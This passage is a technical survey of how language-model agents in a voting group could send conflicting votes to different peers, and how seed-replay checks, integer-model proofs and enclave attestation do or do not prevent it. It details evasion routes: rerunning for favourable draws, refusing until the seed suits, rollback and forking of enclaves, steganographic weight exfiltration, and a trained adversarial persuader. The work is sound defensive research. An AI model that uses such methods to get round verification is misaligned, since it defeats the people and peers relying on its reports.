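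According to *Sable*, published in November 2026, current kernels still do not fix the order of every sum. Exact reproducibility can also make inference much slower. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving what a commercial model computed, gives the example of Verde, which settles disputes by having several machines rerun a computation. Verde's library of reproducible operations slows inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

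Rounding noise does not cause equivocation if A runs its model once and sends everyone the signed result. The noise matters when a group has no counter and relies on reruns to give the same vote, or when a checker has to decide whether a vote it cannot reproduce is dishonest.

### Replaying a text with its seed

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a check that tolerates some noise. The checker needs the weights, the transcript and the seed.

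1. It feeds the prompt and the finished text into its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position. This is often three to five times faster than generating the text, because the model can process many tokens in parallel.
2. At each position it adds the noise that the seed prescribes and notes which token it would have picked.
3. If that is the token in the text, the position scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the amount by which the checker's token beats the one in the text.
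4. It averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set on honest runs.

In symbols, with ℓ for the model's scores, g for the noise, v for the checker's token and c for the token in the text, the score at one position is

δ = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓ_c + T g_c)

The researchers cap very large values so that a few freak positions cannot dominate the average.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2,000 chat prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. To see how much honest setups differ, they varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the model, and the serving software. They then introduced faults, such as a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or weights stored with 4 bits each.

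For the two smaller models, a checker with the right seed picked the same token as the provider about 99% of the time on every honest setup. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figure was almost 100% on identical machines, 97% between two types of GPU, and 95% between two software packages. The researchers considered the last difference too large to count as noise and left one of the packages out of their main comparison. A group of companies would likewise have to decide which setups count as running the agreed model.

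Differences in the transcript can look like faults too. The researchers sent the same prompts at temperature zero to five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B and compared the replies with those from their own copy. The replies from Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged noticeably. Both services wrapped the user's messages in an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the divergence. A checker that rebuilds A's transcript from the peer messages alone could also use the wrong template or system prompt and accuse an honest agent.

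A wrong seed leaves most tokens unchanged, because most tokens in ordinary prose are nearly certain whatever the seed. The checker's token still matched 85% of the time for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 76% for Llama, so the checker needs a longer text to detect a wrong seed. The table shows how well the average score separated wrong-seed texts from honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of machines. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-seed text scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

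| Tokens checked | AUC for a wrong seed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.9999 |
| 300 | 1.0000 |

Across the three models, the method reliably detected a wrong seed within about 100 to 500 tokens. A small change in temperature was much harder to detect. With the same model and mixture of machines, and a 1% limit on false alarms, the average score did no better than guessing even after 10,000 tokens. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 lowers a 0.7 probability of "commit" to about 0.684, which changes the vote in 1.6% of slots.

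The temperature change was detectable after a few thousand tokens when provider and checker used the same type of machine. It also showed up in a simpler statistic that needs no seed, the average improbability of the text under the model. But an operator can manipulate that statistic. When the researchers substituted a cheaper version of the model and adjusted its temperature until the average matched, the simpler check was almost useless, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

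### Why activation fingerprints cannot show sampling

The same study includes a second check, Activation-DiFR, which compares activation fingerprints instead of tokens. The model's internal state at each position consists of thousands of numbers. The provider and the checker both compress these into a few numbers with the same random projection, which roughly preserves distances between states. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier fingerprint of this kind, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

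Fingerprints are very sensitive to changes in the model. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed up to 300. Activation-DiFR also doesn't need a shared seed, which suits a customer who mainly suspects the provider of using a cheaper model.

Fingerprints match any text that the operator runs through the model, whoever wrote it, so a match doesn't show how A chose its vote. The operator can type "commit" for B and "abort" for C after the same reasoning, and both will match perfectly.

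Measurements support this. When Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation-DiFR on texts sampled with the wrong seed and limited false alarms to 1%, the AUC was 0.51 with either one token or sixteen. More data doesn't help because the forward pass is correct.

### When the vote is a single token

Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens, but its accuracy depends on averaging over hundreds of tokens, and a vote may be only one token long. Including A's reasoning in the sample does not solve this. If A reasons for 300 tokens before it votes, the operator can leave the reasoning unchanged and alter only the last token, which barely affects the average.

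A related test simulated a sampler that, 1% of the time, ignored the model's scores and picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed machines, the ordinary average did not detect this fault. A version that counted only the most extreme scores detected it, but using 10,000 tokens. A peer that wants to check a vote therefore has to judge the vote token separately.

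How much one token can prove depends on the machines. Take the earlier case in which "commit" has probability 0.7 and the random number 0.82 gives "abort". For two options we can convert this into the noise that Token-DiFR uses. "Abort" wins by

ln(0.82 / 0.18) − ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.67

If the operator sends "commit" anyway, that token scores 0.67. For Llama on identical machines, about one honest token in a thousand or fewer scored that badly. For Qwen3-30B-A3B generated on one type of GPU and checked on another, about one in a hundred did. At that second rate, if seven agents each cast 100 votes, a rule that treated every such score as cheating would produce about seven false accusations. The number could well be higher, because these rates are averages over all tokens and disagreements occur mainly where the model's leading tokens have similar probabilities, as they often do in a vote.

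Some votes can go either way even with the correct seed. Suppose the boundary between "commit" and "abort" is 0.7, and rounding noise can move it by up to 0.002 in either direction. A random number of 0.6995 can then give "commit" on one run and "abort" on the next. The random number falls between 0.698 and 0.702 in 0.4% of slots, so the chance of at least one such vote over 100 slots is 33%.

The 0.002 is only an illustration, but it is not unreasonably large. A shift of about 0.01 in the difference between the two scores is enough to cause it. Karvonen and colleagues modelled the noise in such differences with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.08 in one variant of their method.

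In an open slot, the operator can rerun A in different batches until A has produced both votes. The two records then have the same weights, settings, seed and transcript hash, and differ only in the vote. A checker that replays either record finds at most a tiny score, which it has to attribute to rounding.

He can also look for open slots if he controls the context. How he does this depends on where the seed comes from:

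- If the seed depends on the transcript, each harmless change of wording gives him a 0.4% chance of an open slot. He needs 250 attempts on average, or about a quarter of an hour at a few seconds each.
- If the seed depends only on the session and slot and he already knows it, he can adjust the wording until the probability of "commit" is close to the random number. For 0.82, he needs a probability between about 0.818 and 0.822.

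If the enclave fixes the transcript before it derives the seed, he cannot search and must wait for one of the 0.4% of slots that are open by chance.

Reasoning gives the operator more chances to get a different text. If each of 300 reasoning tokens has a 0.4% chance of being open, 70% of texts contain at least one open token, from which they can diverge. Many of the divergent texts will still end in the same vote, but the operator needs only one that doesn't. A trusted counter limits him to one signed vote, but he can still choose which one.

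### Half a percent is too much for a vote

Rinberg and colleagues, who were worried about theft of a model's weights, used the same replay idea to limit how much a dishonest operator can hide in its outputs. An attacker who controls a server can use steganography, encoding stolen data in ordinary replies by choosing among plausible tokens. If the checker knows the seed, few tokens remain plausible, so the attacker can encode little without being detected.

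The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who wants to avoid detection can smuggle out less than 0.5% of the data he could otherwise send. The paper estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model through a server's normal traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, the company might have noticed the theft or replaced the model.

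This is a strong result against theft, but a limit that makes it impractical to steal a terabyte can still leave plenty of room to turn a "commit" into an "abort", which takes only one bit. Half a percent leaves one bit in 200, or one per 25 letters of plain text. This figure is an average over a lot of traffic, so it doesn't mean that the operator can place the bit exactly where A votes.

The false-alarm rate also matters if companies fine each other when a check fails. The paper's abstract gives the rate as below 10⁻², but its list of contributions gives it as below 10⁻²%, a limit a hundred times lower.

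The paper also excludes models that give away their weights as part of their intended behaviour, because its check looks only for departures from that behaviour. A model that has learned to tell sellers "commit" and payers "abort" would pass the check for the same reason.

### Exact proofs with an integer model

*Sable* removes the noise by changing the model. It converts the weights and every step of the calculation to integers, with a fixed rule for each rounding. Integer sums do not depend on the order of addition, so every machine that follows the rules gets the same result.

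Sampling works like the inverse method, but with whole numbers. The most likely token gets a weight of 4,096 and the others get proportionally less. If "commit" has probability 0.7 and "abort" 0.3, the weights are 4,096 and 1,755, which add up to 5,851. The sampler multiplies this total by the random number and rounds down, so a random number of 0.82 gives 4,797. "Commit" covers the numbers from 0 to 4,095 and "abort" covers the rest, so the vote is "abort". The boundary is still near 0.7, but rounding noise can no longer move it.

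The server then produces a cryptographic proof of the following statement. Given a commitment to the weights, a decoding policy, a prompt, a reply and a nonce from the client, the reply is exactly the text that the integer model generates from that prompt with the prescribed seed. The proof also covers the stopping rule, so the server cannot cut a reply short. The seed is

r = H(n, C, H(x), D)

where H is a hash function, n the client's nonce, C the commitment to the weights, x the prompt and D the policy. The server cannot choose this seed directly. The client must see the whole prompt, including any system prompt, because a proof for a longer prompt with hidden instructions would be a proof of a different statement.

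Such proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an inference by the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, though the proof was only 183 kilobytes. *Sable* proves an inference by Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, in 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

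The proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. If seven agents each proved one vote with a context of that length, a round would cost about 45 cents. Each agent would download more than 800 megabytes and spend almost two minutes checking its six peers' proofs. This may be acceptable for a large purchase, but it is too slow for a long negotiation.

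The conversion also changes what the model writes. On a standard set of Wikipedia texts, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 8.3% higher than the original's, while that of a common 8-bit version was 0.7% higher. The integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. The original could vote differently from the integer version on the same prompt, so the companies would have to agree on the integer version itself.

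A group might adopt the integer model and leave out the proofs. Any peer with the weights and the transcript could then rerun a vote and expect exactly the same word, which would close the 0.4% of open slots. With 32 requests at a time, the integer model generated text at 79% of the speed of the 8-bit version, although it took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. Despite this moderate slowdown, it seems the more practical option for agents that can share weights.

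A's owner may not want to share the model's weights. The proofs in *Sable* are not zero-knowledge, and each one reveals small pieces of them. After about 19,000 proofs, a client could reconstruct the whole model.

### Refusing until the seed suits

The server can still influence the draw by refusing to answer. Once it has the client's nonce, it can compute the seed, check the vote and claim to be unavailable if the result is unfavorable. The client then sends a new nonce, which gives the server another draw.

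*Sable* suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send a nonce only after the server has committed to answering. Both methods work better on a reliable network, where B can tell a refusal from a delay. At temperature zero the nonce has no effect on the reply, so the server gains nothing by waiting for another one.

An honest server may also have to give up without answering, because the integer model is undefined if an intermediate number becomes too large. No such overflow occurred in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to provoke it. Someone who knows the weights could still search for a prompt that causes one, and an operator who found such a prompt could use it as an excuse to suppress a vote. If the weights are public, a client can at least rerun the model to confirm that it fails on that prompt.

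### FlashProve and proofs that tolerate errors

FlashProve, which Anthropic published in 2026, also turns the model into an integer function, but its proofs hide the weights. That would suit a company that wants to keep A's model secret. According to *Sable*, FlashProve works with Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. On one GPU it proves about 111 tokens per second when it handles 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together. Anthropic has also verified the protocol's security with the proof checker Lean, but not the code that implements the protocol.

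According to *Sable*, FlashProve does not check sampling. By default, each proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a given window of text. Song describes the system as covering "greedy or fixed-seed decoding". The two accounts differ on whether it covers fixed-seed decoding, but both include the top choice at temperature zero.

The default works well for a one-word vote at temperature zero if A votes immediately. If A reasons first, its reasoning becomes part of the window, and the proof shows only that the vote follows from that window. The operator could write the reasoning himself, end it with a firm recommendation to commit, and then obtain a valid proof that the model's next word is "commit". An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring the model's top choice, so the operator probably still has some freedom to alter the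 text.

A truncated reply also passes as a complete one. If A writes "commit, provided the goods are insured", the operator can deliver only "commit". A one-word vote field avoids this.

Song instead proves statements about ordinary floating-point inference. He argues that an honest provider cannot always prove its output with an integer model, because integer and floating-point inference can diverge near a sampling tie. His proofs allow for rounding and for some violations of the sampling rule. Just under half of the generated tokens may break the rule at the default setting, and just under a tenth may do so at the strictest setting he lists.

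This is reasonable if the aim is to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, since that affects most tokens. It does not protect a vote, because the vote can be one token in a reply of a hundred. Song explicitly excludes from the guarantee small changes to the output and a provider that tries its own nonces until it likes the result. The proofs are also slow. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took about 570 seconds, roughly 100 times as long as generating the reply.

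### Two valid proofs for one slot

Even the strictest of these methods, the integer model with a proof for every vote, does not stop A's operator from sending conflicting votes. He can run the model twice, withhold C's "ready" report from one run, and send the "commit" to B and the "abort" to C, each with a valid proof. Both votes would also pass Token-DiFR, with a divergence score of zero.

The proofs don't contradict each other, because they are about different prompts. Each ties an output to an input, but neither can show that A did not use another input for another peer. The statement in *Sable* has no field for a session or a slot. The companies could use a hash of the session and slot as the nonce, so that both proofs would at least refer to slot 12. But the missing report would still change the prompt, which would change the seed and possibly the vote.

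Even a single proof can contain both votes. *Sable* allows a client to combine several prompts in one batch, and the sampler draws different random numbers for each. If the batch contains A's prompt twice, the two outputs can disagree, as any two fresh draws can, and the proof is still valid. If the operator showed one half of the result to B and the other to C, both would see the conflict when they checked the proof, because each needs the whole batch to do so.

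## Experiments in which language-model agents try to agree

Researchers have put language-model agents into groups with faulty members and counted how often the honest ones still agree. In almost all of these experiments, a faulty agent has to send every peer the same message. Experiments with this restriction cannot measure the damage from equivocation, such as A sending "commit" to B and "abort" to C, but they do show how easily agreement fails even without it.

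### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of Qwen3 models try to settle on an integer between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number, and every agent sent a proposal and a reason in each round. A run succeeded if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then held the same number, provided an honest agent had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another.

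Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and the success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. The model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and the one with 8 billion in 15.8%. Mentioning in the prompt that faulty agents might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. The researchers then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones, with 25 runs for each number. Adding just one made the success rate collapse, mostly because the group ran out of time.

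The rules of this experiment explicitly forbid equivocation, which could otherwise prevent agreement. Suppose four honest agents propose 20, four propose 30, and each moves to the number it sees most often. If the one faulty agent has to broadcast, it breaks the tie by naming either number, and the group agrees. If it can message each agent separately, it can send 20 to the first four and 30 to the others. Each half then sees a five-to-four majority for its own number and keeps it, and the faulty agent can repeat this every round. The pseudocode that Berdoz and colleagues published already indexes each message by recipient, so allowing equivocation looks like a small change.

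Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B. At a temperature of 0.5, the honest agents agreed in 70% of runs without faulty agents, 10% of runs with two and 30% of runs with four. Each figure is rough because it comes from only ten runs. The researchers then added ordinary code that deleted the highest and lowest proposals and passed the rest to the model. The code removed as many proposals from each end as there were faulty agents. With this filter, every run with two or four faulty agents succeeded.

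The filter worked even with more faulty agents than the theory allows for. Anand and Pappas attribute this to their faulty agents pushing towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes proposals by design. These agents also had to broadcast. In the example with 20 and 30, the filter would delete one 20 and one 30, leaving each half with a four-to-three majority for its own number. The classical algorithm copes with this because its agents average the remaining numbers, which brings the halves closer together. A model instructed to move towards the bulk of the proposals may not do that.

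A trained adversary can greatly reduce agreement even when it sends every peer the same message. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to disrupt three honest agents based on Qwen3.5-9B. The honest agents agreed on a position between 0 and 20 in 45.8% of games without an attacker and in 14.0% with the trained one. An untrained model instructed to prevent agreement lowered the rate only to 32.4%. If persuasion alone has this effect, an experiment on equivocation has to separate the effect of conflicting messages from that of persuasion. Otherwise, researchers will attribute failures to conflicting messages that a single persuasive message would also have caused.

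### Agreeing on a correct answer

Other experiments use questions with known answers and count how often the group is right. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, tested seven agents, up to six of them faulty, on ten maths questions and ten safety questions. They used pairs of stronger and weaker models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. With six faulty agents and every agent connected to every other, the group was right on 90% of the maths questions and 80% of the safety questions. When the agents formed a chain instead, the figures were 70% and 20%.

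The researchers then weighted each answer by the agent's confidence, which they read from the model's internal state. The group picks the answer with the highest average confidence, so one agent with a confidence of 0.985 outweighs six with 0.055 each. This gave the right answer to every question in both sets, even with six of the seven agents faulty. Zheng and colleagues present this as far exceeding the classical limit, which requires fewer than a third of agents to be faulty. However, that limit covers agents that may do anything, including sending conflicting messages, whereas each agent here supplied one answer and one confidence score. Ten questions are also very few. A method that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right about 6% of the time.

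The result also depends on faulty agents not faking their confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested the method using self-reported confidence, with adversarial agents that always reported 1.0. One test grouped three adversarial agents with four agents running GPT-5.6-sol, which had solved every problem in a maths competition set before they communicated. The group's majority answer was right on only 10% of the problems. The paper proposes that each agent instead score its neighbours' answers itself and ignore up to three that score worse than its own, which raised the figure to 93.3%. In a group of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, all connected to each other, the proposed method scored 80% on 100 maths problems, compared with 43% using self-reported confidence.

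The experiments never include conflicting messages, although the paper's definition of an adversarial agent allows them. Every agent broadcasts one response, and the adversary only repeats a wrong answer with false confidence. The proposed remedy would probably not help B and C, because "commit" and "abort" may each look reasonable to the agent that receives it, whereas an agent can often recognise a wrong solution to a maths problem.

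Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, account for conflicting messages, which they call fork attacks. In their system, DecentLLMs, worker agents write answers and evaluator agents score them. The workers ran Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and the evaluators ran stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The system answered 71 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two simulated voting rules. On one example question with eight honest evaluators, it chose a correct answer when six dishonest evaluators gave a bad answer full marks, but not when seven did.

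Workers and evaluators send everything by reliable broadcast, which should block fork attacks. The simulated faulty workers only inserted advertisements and changed numbers, and the faulty evaluators only gave unfair scores. No agent sent conflicting messages to different peers, so the experiments don't show whether the broadcast blocks such attacks or how much it slows the system down.

### The proof attributed to Jo and Park

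Jo and Park do not prove that stochastic agents need new verification primitives, although Chu credits them with doing so. Their paper relies on an existing formal result, that a dishonest minority cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to a set of others, and the evaluators use it to combine their scores. The system also assumes signed messages, a known limit on network delays and an honest majority in each group.

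The paper assumes that honest agents' answers stay within the range expected from a known probability distribution. In discussing future work, it calls getting consistent output from non-deterministic models a key challenge if blockchain programs are to rely on them.

There are better arguments that existing methods may not work for language-model agents. Xu and Ounis point out that classical protocols agree on byte-identical values, which language models' proposals do not supply. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that a correct participant in such a system can reason differently from another with the same inputs, so divergence alone does not make it Byzantine. Both are good reasons to design the messages carefully, but neither shows that existing methods must fail. If A's vote is a fixed word and a trusted counter signs it, B and C can check it without knowing how A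 arrived at it.

### How much the answer depends on the draw and the recipient

Ju and colleagues also gave the honest agents' model the same context a second time and compared the new decision with the recorded one. The two matched 71.0% of the time in the number game and 78.1% of the time in a debate over multiple-choice questions. An agent that called the model separately for two peers, with the same context, would therefore give them different decisions about 29% of the time in the number game and 22% in the debate. In the first round, before the agents had read any messages, the decisions matched less than 60% of the time. They might well match more often in a vote with only two options.

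Changing who asks can have a larger effect. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of the disputes that Klem and Peters gave it through its API. Chance explains little of this. When they submitted each case to the chatbots' websites three times, 91.4% of the cases had the same outcome every time. Setting the API temperature to zero, for the three models that allowed it, did not change any conclusion about the differences between API and website. But each party told the story from their own side, so the prompts differed in much more than a name, and the 82.3% is a poor estimate of how often A would contradict itself if only the recipient changed.

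Studies that vary the asker's identity more narrowly give mixed results. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models' answers to factual questions were more likely to lean conservative for older people and liberal for younger people. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on a test of common misconceptions varied with the user's stated identity. A probe of the model's internal state found that its factual knowledge hardly changed, so identity seems to affect the answer the model gives rather than what it has learned. However, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that stated identity changed pronouns and answer length in five open models but did not weaken their safety warnings.

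In these studies, a model answers separate users who have no joint decision to make. Some group experiments do have private channels. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) counts private messages in a game where agents trade votes for rewards. Claude sent 43.2 per 100 agent-rounds, including 19.6 offers of a deal. An agent in this game could promise the same vote to two peers, but finding out whether it did would require comparing its promises, not just counting messages by type.

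### An experiment with separate channels

Engineers routinely test how ordinary consensus software handles equivocation. In *Hydrozoan* (2026), a faulty leader sent one block of transactions to half the replicas and a different block to the other half in every slot it led. All replicas still committed the same sequence, and the median delay rose by only 4 to 5 milliseconds in most of the protocols tested. In *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026), a member signed two different records for the same log position, in 50 trials for each group size. Every honest member detected the conflict, and none committed a conflicting record.

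The same test for language-model agents could use seven agents with attested weights, six of them honest, and a separate channel between each pair. A script would act as the seventh agent's operator. It could rerun the model up to 20 times per slot, edit the context, withhold messages and restore an old copy of the enclave's state, but it could not change the weights or the program. The script would try to get three peers to accept "commit" and the other three to accept "abort".

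The researchers would then switch three bindings on and off:

- **Seed:** the session and slot determine the seed, and the program fixes the temperature.
- **Transcript:** the enclave records a hash of the transcript before it computes the seed, and the hash goes into the signed vote.
- **Counter:** a trusted counter signs only one vote per slot and, if the transcript binding is on, only one transcript hash.

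This gives eight combinations. The theoretical predictions below are for a model that votes "commit" with probability 0.7. "Almost all" means 99.9% of slots, which is the probability that 20 fresh draws include the votes the operator needs.

| Bindings switched on | Slots with conflicting votes | Slots in which the operator gets the vote he wants |
|---|---|---|
| None, or transcript only | Almost all | Almost all |
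| Seed, with or without transcript | Those where an edit to the context changes the vote | Those where the honest vote suits him or an edit changes it |
| Counter, with or without transcript | None | Almost all |
| Counter and seed | None | Those where the honest vote suits him or an edit changes it |
| All three | None | Only those where the honest vote suits him |

Recording both outcomes matters because the counter alone should stop the conflicts, so the other bindings could look useless without the last column, the only one that shows their benefit. The researchers should also run the test with an honest operator whose program calls the model once per recipient and names the recipient in the prompt, to measure how often agents equivocate by accident.

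Ordinary code should count the votes, since groups of language models often fail to agree even when all of them are honest. The prompts should also be the same in every condition, because the wording alone could change the result if only some prompts mentioned private channels. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) describes a four-player game run with six model families. Agents arranged in a ring each saw messages from only two of the other three. All four cooperated in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this restriction, and in 100% when it left out both the restriction and the number of players.

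The test needs many more slots than the 25 runs that Berdoz and colleagues used for each setting. Seeing no conflicts in 25 runs would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 11%, while seeing none in 1,000 independent slots would lower that limit to 0.3%. Eight combinations of 1,000 slots would take at most 208,000 short model runs, less than four times the number of responses Klem and Peters collected.

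Theory cannot determine how often conflicts occur when only the seed is fixed. Suppose A votes with a single token, and withholding C's "ready" report lowers the probability of "commit" from 0.7 to 0.1. A's votes then conflict whenever the random number falls between those values, which happens in 60% of slots. If changing B's name to C's lowers the probability only to 0.68, they conflict in 2%. The actual rate depends on how much such edits change a real model's probabilities.

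## Attested agents in operation and failures of their trusted parts

The proposed experiment lets its script restore an old copy of the enclave's state because operators of real machines can do the same. Companies and researchers have already built attested agents. Their designs differ in how much of the record they sign, but none of the three examined here stops A from giving B and C different votes.

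### The case for trusting an attested agent

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) report in *VET Your Agent* that developers have impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. People who followed such an agent could not tell the model's messages from the developer's, a problem that attested agents address.

Attestation prevents that kind of fraud if the hardware works. If the operator edits A's code, the measurement changes. If he edits a message, the signature no longer matches, and he cannot sign the edited version because the signing key never leaves the enclave. He can still switch A off.

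EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* (2026) describes an enclave as a place that "even the machine's operator can't tamper with or observe". The post presents EigenCloud's favourite entries from a contest it ran in February 2026. In the winning entry, Molt Negotiation, agents keep their strategies inside enclaves, sign every offer, and settle through an escrow account on a blockchain. Another entry, Alfred, is a news assistant that hashes its configuration at startup and attaches the hash to every reply, so that other agents can compare it with the one they expect. EigenCloud hosts agents in enclaves and so has a commercial interest in promoting them, and it describes several of the entries as demos or proofs of concept.

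Jin and colleagues tested whether verification detects tampering. They changed a line of the attested code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation document in 100 and the agent's response in another 100, and verification detected every change. Producing a document took about 100 milliseconds and checking it took 5. Running the agent in an enclave made it 25% to 38% slower. The machine cost 18 times as much as an ordinary one, but only 19 cents an hour.

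The underlying technology is also spreading. *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations used protected computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. Those figures cover all kinds of workloads, not just agents.

If B only worries that A's operator typed the "commit" himself, this is good evidence that he didn't. But none of the simulated attacks involved asking the agent twice and keeping both answers.

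### What three systems sign

Jin and colleagues want to show users that a reply has passed through a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content. The enclave measures the guardrail and the code around it. The developer then loads the agent, including its system prompt, as a secret input that the measurement does not cover. In the experiments, the program called the model, GPT-5.1, over the internet.

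A's operator could therefore load an agent instructed to approve everything and obtain a signed "commit" for B, then load one instructed to refuse everything and obtain a signed "abort" for C. Both documents would show the same measurement, and a content filter would not be expected to block either word. Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as proof of safety, partly because the guardrails make mistakes. The content filter they tested caught only 54% of unsafe examples.

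Verifiable Execution Traces, a framework by Grigor and colleagues, suits agents that call a commercial model through its API. An identity document lists the model, the tools and how to check each one. For model calls, the evidence is a notarised transcript. A third-party notary takes part in the encrypted connection without being able to read it, then signs a commitment to what passed through. B can confirm that the provider's server sent "commit" in reply to a particular request, but has to trust the provider about which weights produced the reply.

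The framework's definition of an authentic message explains why "abort" would pass as well. In simplified form, the set of authentic messages for agent A is

L(A) = { m : some valid run of A contains m as an output }

Grigor and colleagues model the agent's core as a function that may be probabilistic, so the same request can have several valid replies. If the operator asks twice and gets "commit" and then "abort", both belong to L(A), the set of valid messages. The framework guarantees only that the operator cannot pass off a message outside L(A) as the agent's.

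Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can choose which outputs to reveal and can replay old proofs. They suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers. A timestamp would show that a vote came from yesterday's purchase, but it would not help much against two votes the operator obtained a few seconds apart.

VeriTrade is a trading agent that attaches a proof to each decision by Claude Haiku 4.5. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average. At that rate, the host could request ten decisions in about a minute and submit the one he liked best, with a valid proof.

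*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that comes closer to the full record. Omega's platform measures each agent's software, and users verify the resulting report. The agents run in a protected virtual machine, and the model runs on a protected GPU attached to it. Messages between agents go through an orchestrator, a program that checks them against a policy. Each report covers the platform, the agent's code, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise it), the policies, the input, the result and the user's nonce. A log also records calls to the model, tools and other agents.

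Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to verify the attestation protocol. They proved that whenever a user accepts a result, a genuine Omega instance has already computed that result for that request. Again, this does not rule out another run with a different result.

| What the evidence covers | Jin and colleagues | Grigor and colleagues | Bodea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Model name only | Yes |
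| Decoding policy | Only settings in the measured code | Only settings visible in the request | Only settings in the measured code |
| Seed | No | No | No |
| Full transcript | User's input and the response | The request, but the host can hide parts | Input, result and a log of actions |
| Slot counter | No | No | No, but a counter numbers stored log entries |
| Outside model calls | Measured code makes them | A notary signs them | The model runs inside the platform |
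| Would "commit" and "abort" both verify? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Omega might do better with a suitable policy. Its policy language can limit how often an agent calls a function, and one example policy allows a shopping agent a single purchase. The companies could give A a "cast vote" function that sends the same text to every peer, and allow one call per slot. This would work as long as the count survived a restart and the operator could not start a second instance with its own count. The prototype also lacked the hardware privilege levels meant to separate agents from the platform, so its tests are better evidence of its speed than of its isolation.

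Alfred's configuration hash would not expose a conflict either, because B and C would see the same correct hash even if they received opposite replies. In Molt Negotiation, the escrow account may protect the parties better than the enclaves do, because both sides settle through one public record and so should at least see the same final terms.

Ordinary code, rather than a language model, should check the attestation evidence, whatever it covers. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to play an inventor's agent and scored from 0 to 1 how much each revealed about an invention. When the prompt said that the agent was running in an enclave, the average score was 0.445. Adding a simulated successful attestation check raised it only to 0.468. Seven models revealed more after the successful check and three revealed less, with GPT-4o's score falling by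 0.53. A failed check lowered the average to 0.091. If B leaves it to a model to decide how much to trust a valid attestation, the decision may depend mostly on which model B uses.

### Restored and duplicated enclaves

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so a program that needs its state later has to save it on an ordinary disk. The program encrypts the file, which prevents the operator from reading or changing it but not from keeping old versions.

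*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) describes two attacks that this makes possible. In a rollback attack, the operator restarts the enclave and gives it an outdated file. In a forking attack, the operator runs several copies of the enclave at once and connects different users to different copies. Both attacks violate state continuity, the property that an enclave's state only moves forward.

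Suppose A saves its state after slot 11 and then votes "commit" in slot 12. The operator delivers the vote to B, stops the enclave and restores the file from slot 11. A's program now has no record of its vote. This time the operator withholds C's "ready" report, so A votes "abort", and he delivers that vote to C. If he starts two copies from the slot 11 file, he can get both votes at the same time.

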